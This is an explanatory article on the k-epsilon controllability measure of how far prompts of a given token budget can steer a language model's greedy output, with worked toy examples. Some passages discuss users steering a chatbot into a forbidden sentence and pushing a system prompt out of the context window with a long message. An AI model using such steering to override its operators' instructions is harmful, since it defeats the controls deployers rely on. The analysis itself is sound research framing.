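# The k-epsilon controllability definition for language model prompting

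## What the definition says

k-epsilon controllability is a measure of how far a person can steer a language model by placing text in front of whatever the model has to read. Aman Bhargava and colleagues introduced it in October 2023 and changed its wording in July 2024. In rough terms, a model is k-epsilon controllable on a collection of examples if a prompt of at most k tokens can bring about the wanted output in all but a fraction epsilon of them. So k is a budget, the greatest length a prompt may have, and epsilon is a tolerated rate of failure. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and heating plants.

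### Tokens, probabilities and greedy decoding

A language model reads and writes text as a string of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The finite set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary, V. The Llama models that Bhargava and colleagues tested have a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and the Falcon models have 65,536.

For any sequence of tokens, the model computes only the probability that each token in V comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens, a few of which ("a", "located") would also make sense. To get a longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

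The program can pick the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt may give a different text on every run. Or it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, greedy decoding makes generation deterministic, so each starting sequence has exactly one continuation of any given length. Bhargava and colleagues assume greedy decoding throughout their definition, and much of what follows depends on that assumption.

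### Reachable and controllable

Control theorists describe a system by its state (what you need to know about it now to predict what it will do next), its input (what the person steering it can choose) and its output (what an observer sees at the end). An output is reachable from a starting state if some input makes the system produce it.

A delivery van can serve as an example of a system. Its state is its position on the road network, its input is the driver's use of the wheel and pedals, and its output is the address where it ends up. Ten litres of fuel let it reach a certain set of addresses from the depot, and twenty litres let it reach all of those and more. The van would be controllable in the strict sense if it could get from every starting point to every address, so a single island without a ferry would make it uncontrollable. A dispatcher probably cares more about the share of jobs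 on the list, each with its own starting point and address, that are out of range on ten litres. If three jobs in a hundred are out of range, that share is 0.03. In k-epsilon controllability, k corresponds to the amount of fuel and epsilon to the dispatcher's share.

*GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring the controllability of generative models, gives the textbook definition, in which a system is controllable on a set of outputs if every starting state can reach every member of that set. This already allows for partial success, because the set may be much smaller than the set of everything the system could output. But if even one member is unreachable from some starting state, the system is not controllable on that set.

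These terms carry over easily to language models. In *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post that presents the work in plain language, the model is the "plant", control theory's word for the thing one wants to steer, and the prompt is the control signal. The person steering the model doesn't control all the text it reads. For example, a company that runs a chatbot writes its standing instructions, but not the customer's message or the results of any tools the software calls. This given part is the imposed text, x0, which Bhargava and colleagues call the initial state. The part one can choose freely is the control prompt, u, which comes before x0 in the published experiments. The desired output is the target, y.

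### The definition in symbols

Take an imposed text x0 and a budget of k tokens. The reachable set is everything that some control prompt within the budget can make the model write:

R^k(x0) = { y : there is a u of at most k tokens such that greedy decoding from u followed by x0 gives y }

Now take a dataset D of text-target pairs, each consisting of one imposed text and one target. The model is k-epsilon controllable with respect to D if

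Pr { y ∉ R^k(x0) } ≤ ε, for (x0, y) drawn at random from D.

A dataset D is k-epsilon controllable if, for a pair drawn at random from D, the probability that no control prompt of k tokens or fewer produces its target is at most epsilon. If D is finite and every pair counts equally, this probability is the fraction of pairs that have no such prompt.

The prompt u may differ for each pair. Whoever looks for it knows both the imposed text and the target, and may tailor u to them. A low epsilon therefore implies only that a working prompt exists for most pairs, not that any single prompt works across the dataset.

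Bhargava and colleagues, for example, took 5,000 short strings from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia text. They used the last token of each string as the target and the tokens before it as the imposed text. For Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, they reported an epsilon of 0.0284 at a budget of 10. This means that for about 97% of the strings, the search found a prompt of ten or fewer tokens that, placed before the imposed text, made the target the model's most likely next token. It found no such prompt for the other 142 strings. It is harder to establish that none exists, which matters when estimating epsilon.

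### What epsilon is a probability of

Epsilon is a share of failed pairs, not a threshold on the target's probability under the model. The "Pr" in the formula refers to the random choice of a pair from D. The model's own next-token probabilities matter only through greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest probability.

A control prompt succeeds if it makes the target token more probable than any other token, by however small a margin. Suppose that, after the control prompt and an imposed text, the model gives the target a probability of 0.12 and no other token more than 0.11. The prompt succeeds, although random sampling would produce the target only about one time in eight. If the target instead has a probability of 0.45 and another token has 0.46, the prompt fails, even though the target is almost four times as probable as in the first case.

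An epsilon of 0.03 therefore means that 3% of pairs have no working prompt, not that the right prompt fails 3% of the time. Under greedy decoding, a working prompt succeeds on every run, apart from numerical quirks of the hardware, and a pair without one fails on every run. Other researchers build a threshold into reachability itself. In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), for example, an output counts as reachable if the model produces it with at least a stated probability. From here on, tau denotes that kind of threshold, and epsilon denotes only the share of pairs that fail.

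For a target y of several tokens, greedy decoding has to produce each token in turn. The first token of y must be the model's top choice after u and x0, the second must be the top choice after u, x0 and the first token, and so on to the end. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) applies the same condition in reverse. It starts from a token sequence, collects all the prompts of a given length that lead to it under greedy decoding, and calls the sequence accessible if there is at least one. These prompts are "soft", meaning sequences of numerical vectors that need not correspond to any tokens, so the collection can include prompts that nobody could type. For k-epsilon controllability, only prompts made of actual tokens count.

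### Two wordings, and why the later one behaves better

The formula above dates from July 2024. In the October 2023 wording, Bhargava and colleagues called a model k-epsilon controllable when the probability of failure equals epsilon, rather than being at most epsilon. Targets were single tokens, and the model received the control prompt all at once. The 2024 wording allows targets of any length, and the input enters one token at a time, with each new token coming from either the person steering or the model. The 2024 form seems to have remained in use. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines control theory with language models, restates it with the "at most" sign and with targets of any length.

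Replacing "is" with "at most" has the largest logical effect of these changes, though it looks the most trivial. It makes the property monotone, which here means that a model that meets one requirement also meets every weaker one.

If a model's true failure rate over pairs at budget 10 is 0.0284, then under the later wording it is controllable at any epsilon of at least 0.0284, including 0.03 and 0.05. Under the older wording, read literally, it is controllable only at an epsilon of exactly 0.0284, so it would not qualify at 0.05. That is absurd if epsilon is meant as a tolerance.

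Any prompt of at most 10 tokens is also a prompt of at most 12 tokens, so anything reachable with k = 10 is also reachable with k = 12. Every pair that fails at 12 therefore also fails at 10, and the failure rate at 12 cannot exceed the rate at 10. With "at most epsilon", a model that meets (10, 0.03) also meets (12, 0.03). With "is epsilon", it usually won't, because the two extra tokens make the model easier to steer and will probably push the rate below 0.03.

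Under either wording, the failure rate falls or stays level as k grows. The older wording gives one value of epsilon for each k, which forms a curve. The later wording includes every point on or above that curve, which suits statements such as "this model meets the requirement". In practice people still report the curve, since the smallest epsilon that holds at a given k is the most informative value.

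The argument for k also depends on the phrase "at most k tokens". If the budget meant exactly k tokens, the sets would no longer necessarily be nested, because a 5-token prompt may work while every way of padding it to 6 tokens changes the model's top choice.

Every model is k-epsilon controllable at epsilon = 1, for any k and any dataset, because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Calling a model "k-epsilon controllable" without specifying k, epsilon and the dataset therefore conveys no information.

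### Why a share of failures instead of a yes or no

Bhargava and colleagues also define a strict property called output controllability. A model is output controllable if every possible output is reachable from every imposed text, meaning that the reachable set from each x0 is V*, the set of all finite token sequences. This definition carries over the classical notion directly, but nobody can check whether a model satisfies it, because it covers texts and outputs of every length. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are 65,536^10, or about 10^48, imposed texts of only ten tokens.

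For a single target, it is also harder to prove that the target is unreachable than that it is reachable. One working prompt is enough to prove reachability, but proving unreachability requires ruling out every prompt, and there are infinitely many if prompt length is unlimited.

Limiting prompts to a budget of k tokens makes the search finite, but it also makes strict controllability impossible for every language model. There are fewer prompts of at most k tokens than outputs of k + 1 tokens, and under greedy decoding each prompt yields exactly one output of that length. So for any model, imposed text and budget, some output of k + 1 tokens is unreachable. Strict controllability on a fixed budget therefore cannot distinguish models that are easy to control from those that are hard to control.

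The share of failures does separate them, and one can estimate it by drawing a few thousand pairs from D, trying to solve each, and counting the failures. The number of pairs needed depends on the desired precision, not on how many sequences exist. The blog post describes k-epsilon controllability as a "tractable statistical metric" for this reason. However, Nosrati and colleagues call its empirical analysis challenging because the space of token sequences is large and has little structure to guide a search. They also point out that the prompts one finds give only a lower bound on the reachable set.

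The other drawback is that epsilon depends on both the model and the dataset. In the blog post's figures for a budget of ten tokens, the correct next token of a Wikitext passage is reachable over 97% of the time. When the targets are instead the 75 tokens the model ranks as most likely to come next, the figure drops to "at least 85%".

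## Describing a language model as a controlled system

An epsilon value applies to a particular system, so anyone estimating one must first specify the system's state, who writes into it, and the order in which the text arrives. The 2023 version of *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues) defined the system with only a state, an input and an output. The 2024 revision added time steps and a rule for getting from one state to the next.

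### The parts of the system

Time runs in whole steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each step adds one token. A step has no fixed duration. A person may spend a minute on a token that the model would produce in a few milliseconds.

The state x(t) is the whole text so far, so the state space is V*. A state must contain everything needed to predict what comes next, and the text does. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the activity of its layers depends only on the input text, so neither needs to be part of the state. *Taming AI Bots* describes the network itself as a map without memory, so apart from chance in sampling, it responds to a given text in the same way whenever the text arrives.

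The input u(t) is either one token from V or nothing, written ∅. Entering ∅ hands the step to the model. The transition rule is then:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if u(t) is a token

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, if u(t) = ∅, where x′ is a token that the model generates after reading x(t)

The plus sign joins a token to the end of the sequence, and greedy decoding fixes the choice of x′.

Finally, the readout h returns the last r tokens of the state, where r is the length of the target. The published formula mistakenly lists the tokens from position t − r to position t, which is r + 1 tokens, and Nosrati and colleagues copy it unchanged. The accompanying text has r tokens, so the first position should be t − r + 1. Code that follows the formula literally will compare outputs of r + 1 tokens with targets of r tokens, so no output will match its target.

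The output can also be read at different times. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This can be described by letting the model run for more than r steps after the prompt and the imposed text, and reading only the last r tokens as output, while the reasoning stays in the state.

The transition rule fits only models that write from left to right, one token at a time. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) say in *Large Language Models* that these models dominate the field today, but also describe diffusion models, which generate a whole block of text by repeatedly removing noise from it. A diffusion model can change many tokens in one step, so it would need a different rule.

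### Five steps, token by token

Suppose every word is one token and the imposed text is "The train leaves". The person steering enters two tokens and then ∅ three times. The model's outputs in this example are invented.

| Step | Input | Who writes | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | The train leaves |
| 1 | from | person | The train leaves from |
| 2 | platform | person | The train leaves from platform |
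| 3 | ∅ | model | The train leaves from platform four |
| 4 | ∅ | model | The train leaves from platform four at |
| 5 | ∅ | model | The train leaves from platform four at noon |

With r = 2, the readout after step 5 is "at noon", so "at noon" is reachable from this imposed text with two control tokens. The person influenced the last three words only by changing what the model read before writing them. If the person had entered ∅ from the start, the model might have added "the station every ten minutes", and the readout would have been "ten minutes".

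### The state only grows

No step removes or changes a token, so every state that follows x0 begins with x0. "The train leaves" can become "The train leaves from platform four", but it can never become "The bus leaves".

Control theorists call a system state controllable if, for any two states, some input takes it from the first to the second. A language model described this way can't be state controllable, however capable it is, because the transition rule never lets an input turn a sequence into one that starts with a different token. With Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, an imposed text of one token rules out all but one in 65,536 of the sequences of any greater length, and each further imposed token divides what is left by 65,536 again. The empty sequence is the one exception, because a user who starts from it can type any sequence.

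This problem does not affect outputs, because the readout ignores the beginning of the state. From the state "The train leaves", the system can output "at noon" even though it cannot reach "at noon" as a state. The definition therefore concerns which outputs are reachable, and output controllability is the only strict property worth considering here.

The 2023 version also uses "state controllability" to mean forcing the model's internal activity to take exact values of one's choosing. Bhargava and colleagues thought this "likely intractable with current LLM technology". That is a guess about neural networks, whereas the impossibility described above follows from adding tokens only at the end.

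*GenCtrl* avoids a growing state by treating each turn of a dialogue as one step. The input is the user's prompt, the state is the model's latest reply, which replaces the reply before it, and the output is a measurement of that reply, such as its length. This is closer to how people use chatbots. But the latest reply is not a state in the strict sense, because the next reply depends on the entire conversation. The toolkit's equation for the next reply does take every earlier reply and prompt as arguments. The sequence of all tokens is enough to predict what comes next, but it gets longer at every step.

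### Taking turns, and the solution that doesn't count

At each step, either the language model or the person steering it writes the new token, never both. By contrast, where a moving van goes next depends on both the driver's steering and the van's momentum.

*Taming AI Bots*, by Soatto and colleagues, has a stricter version of turn-taking, in which the user writes at even steps and the model at odd ones. It then merges each pair of steps into one to avoid tracking whose turn it is. Allowing ∅ as an input is more realistic because turns can have any length, but it assumes that the person steering decides when to let the model write and when to take over again. Someone running an open model on their own computer can do this, but a user of a chat service that returns finished replies can't interrupt after the third word to supply a different fourth word.

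The published measure uses little of this freedom, because the control tokens come in one block and every input after the prompt and the imposed text is ∅. Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as open-loop control, meaning that the person chooses the whole input in advance and doesn't react to the output. Under greedy decoding, reacting would gain nothing, because someone who knows the model can work out its every response beforehand. But spreading the tokens out could help, since ten tokens used one at a time to correct the model when it strays may reach an output that no initial block of ten can. Allowing interruptions as well as the initial block, with the same token budget, could therefore lower epsilon but not raise it.

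Being able to write at any step also creates a loophole, because the person can enter the target themselves. In the train example, they could enter "at" at step 4 and "midnight" at step 5, and the readout would be "at midnight". This works for any target on any model, even one that produces random tokens. With a budget as long as the longest target, epsilon would be zero for every dataset.

Bhargava and colleagues disregard this trivial solution by stipulation, because nothing in the transition rule prevents it. The stipulation is aimed at inputs that spell out the target, and it is less clear how to treat a case where the person writes most of the target and the model adds only the last word. Requiring ∅ at each of the last r steps would settle this, because the model would then write every token of the output. The published experiments meet this requirement, since the target is a single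 token and the model writes it. *GenCtrl* does not need this rule, because a user never writes any part of the model's reply.

A prompt may contain the target. The prompt "Say the words at midnight" may well get the model to write "at midnight", and this counts as control under the definition. The model still has to produce the words, and it may fail to, for example by starting its output with a quotation mark.

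### Before or after the imposed text

In the train example, the control tokens u come after the imposed text x0. The transition rule requires the order x0, then u, then the output, because x0 is the initial state and each step adds a token at the end. But in their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues put u before x0, so they test a slightly different system from the one they define.

The 2023 version has no transition rule. Its readout is the model's most probable next token after u followed by x0, so the formula puts the prompt first, as the experiments do. The 2024 revision introduced a rule for adding tokens but kept the old order in the experiments, so the two no longer match.

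The repair is to start with an empty sequence and treat the imposed text as an input that the person has no choice about. For the longest case in the experiments, it goes like this:

1. At steps 1 to 10, the person enters the ten tokens of u, which they may choose freely.
2. At steps 11 to 41, they must enter the 31 tokens of x0, in order.
3. At step 42, they enter ∅, the model writes one token, and one compares it with the target.

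The imposed text is then a constraint on the input, although the paper calls it the initial state. The choice of name doesn't affect the reported values of epsilon, because they come from running the model on u followed by x0 and looking at the next token.

In a footnote, Bhargava and colleagues describe the placement of the prompt as a "design decision". This is fair, since whoever builds an application decides which text comes first. But prefix control (u before x0) and suffix control (u after x0) are different problems, so a value of epsilon for one does not apply to the other.

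Prefixes and suffixes differ in what they can affect. The model processes each token without access to later ones, so a prefix can change how it processes the whole imposed text, for example by stating that everything below is a list of false statements. A suffix cannot do this, but it has the advantage of being right next to where the model starts to write. The mathematical results of Bhargava and colleagues on self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, concern prefix control for the same reason. They describe which values the control tokens can produce at the positions of the imposed tokens, and control tokens placed later would have no effect at those positions.

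A company that writes a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) exercises prefix control, and the customer's message is the imposed text. However, the company has to write its instructions before it sees the message, while the definition allows a new u for every x0. Prefix control fits the definition better when somebody has a fixed passage and wants a particular continuation, as with the Wikitext strings.

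A user who writes after a fixed system prompt exercises suffix control. This user can realistically tailor u, because the system prompt is the same in every conversation and the user can keep trying until something works. Suffix control is therefore the relevant case for the worry that users could make a chatbot write a forbidden sentence. Bhargava and colleagues' figure for Falcon-7b comes from prefix control and may not transfer to suffix control.

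 This placement also decides what happens when a text gets too long for the model.

### The context window

V* contains sequences of every length, but a real model can process only as many tokens at once as fit in its context window. Baptista and colleagues give a context window of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2. The longest sequence in the published experiments has 42 tokens, about 1% of that, so the limit did not affect those experiments. The limit does matter for long documents and conversations.

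*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes the state space of a model with a window of K tokens. (A Markov chain is a system that moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state.) The states are all sequences of at most K tokens. A shorter sequence grows by one token per step, as in V*. Once the sequence has K tokens, each new token pushes out the oldest one. The paper's toy example has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The state 01 can become 010 or 011, and 011 can become 110 or 111. For GPT-3 the number of states is also finite, but the table of possible single steps has about 10^9,632 entries. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) instead pads short texts with a blank symbol, so that every state has exactly K places.

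With a window, the imposed text eventually drops out of the state. In the toy example, a person who starts from 0 and enters 1 three times passes through 01 and 011 and arrives at 111, which no longer contains the original 0. Anyone allowed to type K tokens can reach any full window from any starting state. State controllability still fails for the complete set of 14 states, because a full window never gets shorter. Where it does hold, it holds trivially, because the person typed the state in.

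When the text exceeds the context window, the oldest tokens are dropped first, and in prefix control these belong to the control prompt u. If u and x0 together exceed the window by five tokens, the first five tokens of u are dropped before the model generates anything. If x0 fills the window, all of u is dropped, and a pair of x0 and target succeeds only if the model would have produced the target without u. In suffix control, the imposed text x0 is dropped first, so a user could push a system prompt out of the window by writing a long enough message.

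Instead of dropping the oldest tokens, an application could keep the system prompt and delete old turns of the conversation, or replace them with a summary. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses a more unusual rule, in which the model starts reading at the beginning of a text too long for its window, adds each new token to the end of the text, and moves the window forward by one token per step. The same model can have a different epsilon under each of these transition rules.

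### Tokens that neither side chose

Chat software usually puts markers around each message to show who is speaking, then adds a final marker that opens the model's turn. The user's message therefore has fixed text on both sides, with the system prompt before it and at least one marker after it, so it is neither a pure prefix nor a pure suffix.

The repair for prefix control extends to this case if we label each step as free (the person picks the token), forced (the token is given) or generated (the input is ∅). The Wikitext experiments then follow the schedule free, forced, generated, and a chat message follows forced, free, forced, generated. Writing out this schedule for a particular product and running the model on exactly that sequence is probably the most reliable way to measure the system people use.

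Chat software may also stop users from typing the markers themselves, in which case the free tokens come from a smaller set than V. Many of the tokens that appeared most often in Bhargava and colleagues' successful prompts were special tokens of this general kind, which ordinary text doesn't contain. Without them, some pairs may have no working prompt, so epsilon can only stay the same or rise.

Tools are harder to include. If a model can search the web, the results enter the state partway through its answer. They are forced tokens, but unlike x0 they are not known in advance, because they depend on the model's query. The system therefore also needs a function that takes the current text and returns the tool's response. If the search engine returns different pages tomorrow, that function changes, and the same prompt can produce a different output even under greedy decoding. Bhargava and colleagues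 note that their general framework also applies to chatbots and models with tools. With these additions it does, but the epsilon values they report come from models without chat templates or tools.

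## Deciding when an output counts as reached

A description of the system, with its free, forced and generated tokens, leaves open what it means for the model to produce a target. The model only computes probabilities, so more than one definition is reasonable, and the choice affects which pairs fail.

Write P(y | u, x0) for the probability that the model gives the target y after reading the control prompt u and the imposed text x0. There are three obvious criteria:

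- **Greedy:** y is the output of greedy decoding. Bhargava and colleagues use this one.
- **Threshold:** P(y | u, x0) is at least tau, a number fixed beforehand.
- **Sampling:** P(y | u, x0) is greater than zero, so y can turn up when a program picks tokens at random.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares decoding to throwing a dart at pieces whose lengths add up to 1, with one piece for each candidate token. The greedy criterion requires the target's piece to be the largest, the threshold criterion requires it to be at least tau long, and the sampling criterion only requires it to exist.

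Each criterion gives a different reachable set. For the threshold criterion it is

R^k_τ(x0) = { y : there is a u of at most k tokens with P(y | u, x0) ≥ τ }

The rest of the definition is unchanged, so epsilon is still the share of pairs whose target lies outside the reachable set. Claiming controllability under this criterion requires values for k, epsilon and tau.

### Why the sampling criterion excludes nothing

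A language model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(token i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_|V|))

Here z_i is the logit of token i. For example, logits of 5, 0 and −5 become probabilities of about 0.993, 0.0067 and 0.000045. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a longer output is a product of token probabilities, so it is positive too.

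Under the sampling criterion, every output is therefore reachable from every imposed text without any prompt. Epsilon is zero at k = 0 for every dataset, even if the model's weights are random. The earlier proof that a fixed budget rules out strict controllability doesn't apply, because it relied on each prompt having only one output of a given length.

In practice, a token can have probability zero. Many programs cut off the least likely tokens before they sample, which sets the probability of those tokens to zero. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out that cutting everything except the most likely token gives greedy decoding. A milder cut gives a criterion that some pairs can fail, but the result then depends on where the programmer put the cut. (A common version keeps the "top k" tokens, where k is unrelated to the prompt budget.) In 32-bit arithmetic,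 rounding also produces a zero when a token's logit is more than about 104 below the highest one.

### The greedy criterion lies between two thresholds

If a one-token target has probability above 1/2, all other tokens together have less than 1/2, so greedy decoding outputs the target.

If the target is the greedy output, it has the largest of |V| probabilities that add up to 1. Their average is 1/|V|, and the largest can't be below the average, so the target's probability is at least 1/|V|.

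Both steps hold for any fixed u and x0, so they also hold for the reachable sets. Every target that some prompt lifts above 1/2 is greedily reachable, and every greedily reachable target passes a threshold of 1/|V|. For the same dataset and budget this gives

ε(τ = 1/|V|) ≤ ε(greedy) ≤ ε(probability above 1/2)

If someone has reported only probabilities, the failure rate for "above 1/2" can be used as an upper limit on the greedy failure rate.

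The two thresholds are equal only when the vocabulary has two tokens. With three tokens they are 1/3 and 1/2, and with Falcon's 65,536 tokens they are about 0.000015 and 0.5. When the target's probability is between the thresholds, whether the target is the greedy output also depends on the probability of the most likely other token.

If two tokens tie for the highest probability, greedy decoding also needs a rule to choose between them, such as taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary. The example below has no ties.

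### A model small enough to solve by hand

Let the vocabulary be V = {a, b, c}, and let the imposed text be either "a" or "b". The control prompt comes before the text and has at most one token. These are all the next-token probabilities:

| Imposed text | Control prompt | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | a |
| a | a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | a |
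| a | b | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | b |
| a | c | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.45 | a |
| b | none | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | b |
| b | a | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | b |
| b | b | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | a |
| b | c | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | c |

The dataset consists of the six possible pairs of a text and a target token, all with equal weight. For the greedy criterion, one looks for the target in the last column, in the rows that belong to the text. For the threshold criterion, one looks for the highest probability the target has in those rows. With tau = 0.4 the results are:

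| Text → target | Highest probability, k = 0 | Highest probability, k = 1 | Greedy, k = 0 | Greedy, k = 1 | τ = 0.4, k = 0 | τ = 0.4, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → a | 0.60 | 0.60 | reached | reached | reached | reached |
| a → b | 0.30 | 0.70 | fails | reached | fails | reached |
| a → c | 0.10 | 0.45 | fails | fails | fails | reached |
| b → a | 0.10 | 0.34 | fails | reached | fails | fails |
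| b → b | 0.80 | 0.80 | reached | reached | reached | reached |
| b → c | 0.10 | 0.70 | fails | reached | fails | reached |
| **Failures** | | | **4 of 6** | **1 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **1 of 6** |

Both criteria give an epsilon of 4/6 without a prompt and 1/6 with one token, but at k = 1 they fail on different pairs, which the epsilons alone don't show. From "a", the prompt c raises the probability of the target c to 0.45. This is above tau but below a's 0.48, so only the threshold criterion counts c as reached. From "b", the prompt b makes a the most probable token at 0.34. This is below tau, so only the greedy criterion counts a as reached.

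The choice of tau matters as much as the choice of criterion. At k = 1, no pairs fail for tau up to 0.34, one fails up to 0.45, two up to 0.60, three up to 0.70, five up to 0.80, and all six above that. The counts also confirm the ordering of the criteria, with no failures at the threshold 1/3, one under the greedy criterion and two under "above 1/2".

Under the sampling criterion, no pair fails even at k = 0, because the table contains no zeros. If the program kept only the two most probable tokens, all six pairs would still pass at k = 1, because c is the second most probable token after the prompt c and the text "a". If it kept only one, a → c would fail, as it does under greedy decoding.

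### What temperature does to each criterion

Sampling programs usually divide every logit by a setting called temperature, T, before the softmax. Lowering T widens the differences between logits. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so the greedy output is the same at every temperature. The probabilities change, however, so anyone who reports tau has to report T as well.

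If the table above gives the probabilities at T = 1, we get those at T = 0.1 by raising each one to the tenth power and rescaling each row to sum to 1. After the prompt c and the text "a", the probability of the target c falls from 0.45 to 0.344. After the prompt b and the text "b", the probability of the target a rises from 0.34 to 0.403. With tau still at 0.4, a → c now fails and b → a now succeeds, so the threshold and greedy criteria agree on all six pairs.

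As T approaches zero, the most probable token's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0, unless there is a tie. At low enough T, any tau strictly between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same result as greedy decoding. Bhargava and colleagues say they chose greedy decoding because it avoids the mathematics of stochastic control and is still the limiting case of random sampling.

The limiting case may not be the one people care about. A company that samples its chatbot's outputs and wants a particular answer reliably would want a tau of perhaps 0.95. A company worried about a forbidden sentence should look at a much lower value, because users can try again. A sentence with a probability of 0.01 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent attempts, though greedy decoding might never produce it. The greedy criterion suits neither purpose especially well, but it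 is a good fit for software that decodes greedily, as many test programs do. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes greedy search as still widely used and gives Google's Gemini report as an example.

### Targets of several tokens

For a target of r tokens, y = y1 y2 … yr, the probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

P(y | u, x0) = P(y1 | u, x0) × P(y2 | u, x0, y1) × … × P(yr | u, x0, y1, …, y(r−1))

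Both halves of the ordering also hold for an output y of r tokens. No factor is greater than 1, so the product can't exceed any single factor. If the product is above 1/2, every factor is too, so each token is the top choice at its step and y is the greedy output. Conversely, if y is the greedy output, each factor is at least 1/|V|, so the product is at least 1/|V|^r.

For example, when the toy model starts from the text "b" with no prompt and r = 2, its top choice is b, with probability 0.80. The sequence is then "bb", the same input as the prompt b followed by the text "b", so the same row of the table applies and the top choice is a, with probability 0.34. The greedy output is "ba", with probability 0.80 × 0.34 = 0.272, well above the lower limit of 1/9 and well below 1/2.

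Longer targets widen the gap between the limits. For ten tokens and Falcon's vocabulary, the lower limit is about 7 × 10^−49. Even if a model assigns each token of its greedy output a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole output falls below 1/2 at the seventh token and is about 0.12 after twenty. A fixed tau for the whole target therefore gets harder to meet as the target length r grows, and epsilons measured with the same tau but different target lengths aren't comparable.

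One could instead apply tau to each token. This is a weaker requirement than applying the same tau to the whole target, because if the product of the token probabilities is at least tau, each of them is too. It removes part of the penalty for length, but tau is then no longer the minimum probability that a user would see the complete target. Anyone reporting a threshold for longer outputs should specify whether it applies to each token or to the whole target.

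For longer targets, greedy decoding may not produce the most probable output. *Beyond Tokens* explains that greedy search can miss a likely word that comes only after a less likely one. Suppose the first token can be *a* with probability 0.5 or *b* with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Greedy decoding starts with *a* and produces an output with probability 0.20, while the most probable output that starts with *b* has probability 0.36. With tau = 0.3, that output counts as reached, but the greedy output doesn't.

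### Thresholds in the control of random systems

Control theorists dealt with chance long before language models existed, usually with thresholds. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) describes reachability as a yes-or-no question when a system is deterministic and as a question of probability when it isn't.

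Their example is a building in which the heating can warm only one room at a time, while random disturbances affect the temperature of every room. The aim is to keep all the temperatures in a desired range, the "safe" set A, from step 0 to step N. A policy π is a rule that chooses the next input by looking at the present state, here the temperatures and the room that is being heated. For each starting state s0, a policy has some probability p^π(s0) of keeping the system in A throughout. Abate and colleagues then collect all the starting states from which the best policy is good enough:

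S*(ε) = { s0 : the highest p^π(s0) over all policies π is at least 1 − ε }

The threshold criterion for language models has the same structure, but it replaces the best policy with the best prompt, staying in the range with writing the target, and 1 − ε with tau.

Epsilon in this formula is the tolerated chance of failure from one starting state, which corresponds to 1 − tau, whereas epsilon in k-epsilon controllability is the share of pairs for which no prompt works. A single claim can involve both tau and the second epsilon. For example, k-epsilon controllability with k = 10, epsilon = 0.03 and tau = 0.9 means that at least 97% of pairs have a prompt of ten or fewer tokens that produces the target at least 90% of the time.

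A policy, unlike a prompt, can also react to the tokens as they appear. Reacting doesn't help under greedy decoding, but it can under random sampling, where a person watching the output may be able to correct an unlucky token. The threshold reachable set for a fixed prompt could therefore be smaller than the set reachable by a person who can interrupt.

Abate and colleagues find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. They give each final state a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. At each earlier step, the value of a safe state is the highest average value of the next state that any input can achieve. Doing this for text would require a value for every possible sequence. But with one fixed prompt and one exact target, there are no inputs to choose and only one path counts as a success, so the calculation reduces to the product of next-token probabilities given above.

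Sivaramakrishnan, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Reachability of Uncontrolled Systems via Probability Measures*, study systems with no control input. They treat all thresholds between 0 and 1 together instead of choosing one. They simulate the system many times from a given state, count how often it meets the requirement, and train a neural network to predict that frequency for other states. In one example they ran 2,000 simulations per state.

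A language model that has read its prompt and is now writing by itself is also a system without control input, so the same kind of simulation would work. It would help when many different outputs count as success, such as any reply that contains a working phone number. For an exact target, simulation isn't needed because the probability can be computed directly. Simulation can score a given prompt but can't find a good one. With 2,000 runs and a true probability of 0.4, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.01.

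Other control theorists measure how far the system ends up from the target. In older work on stochastic epsilon-controllability, some input must bring the state within a distance epsilon of the target with at least a stated probability. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) computes where the system could go without noise, then adds a margin that, with high probability, covers how far the noise can push it from there.

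An error margin makes sense for a temperature, because a room that is half a degree too warm is nearly right. Tokens have no such natural distance. A reply of "midnight" instead of "noon" is not nearly right, and a single different token can change the rest of the text. *GenCtrl* can allow an error margin because it measures a numerical property of each reply. It also has a separate probability cutoff.

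### Tokens that can never be the greedy output

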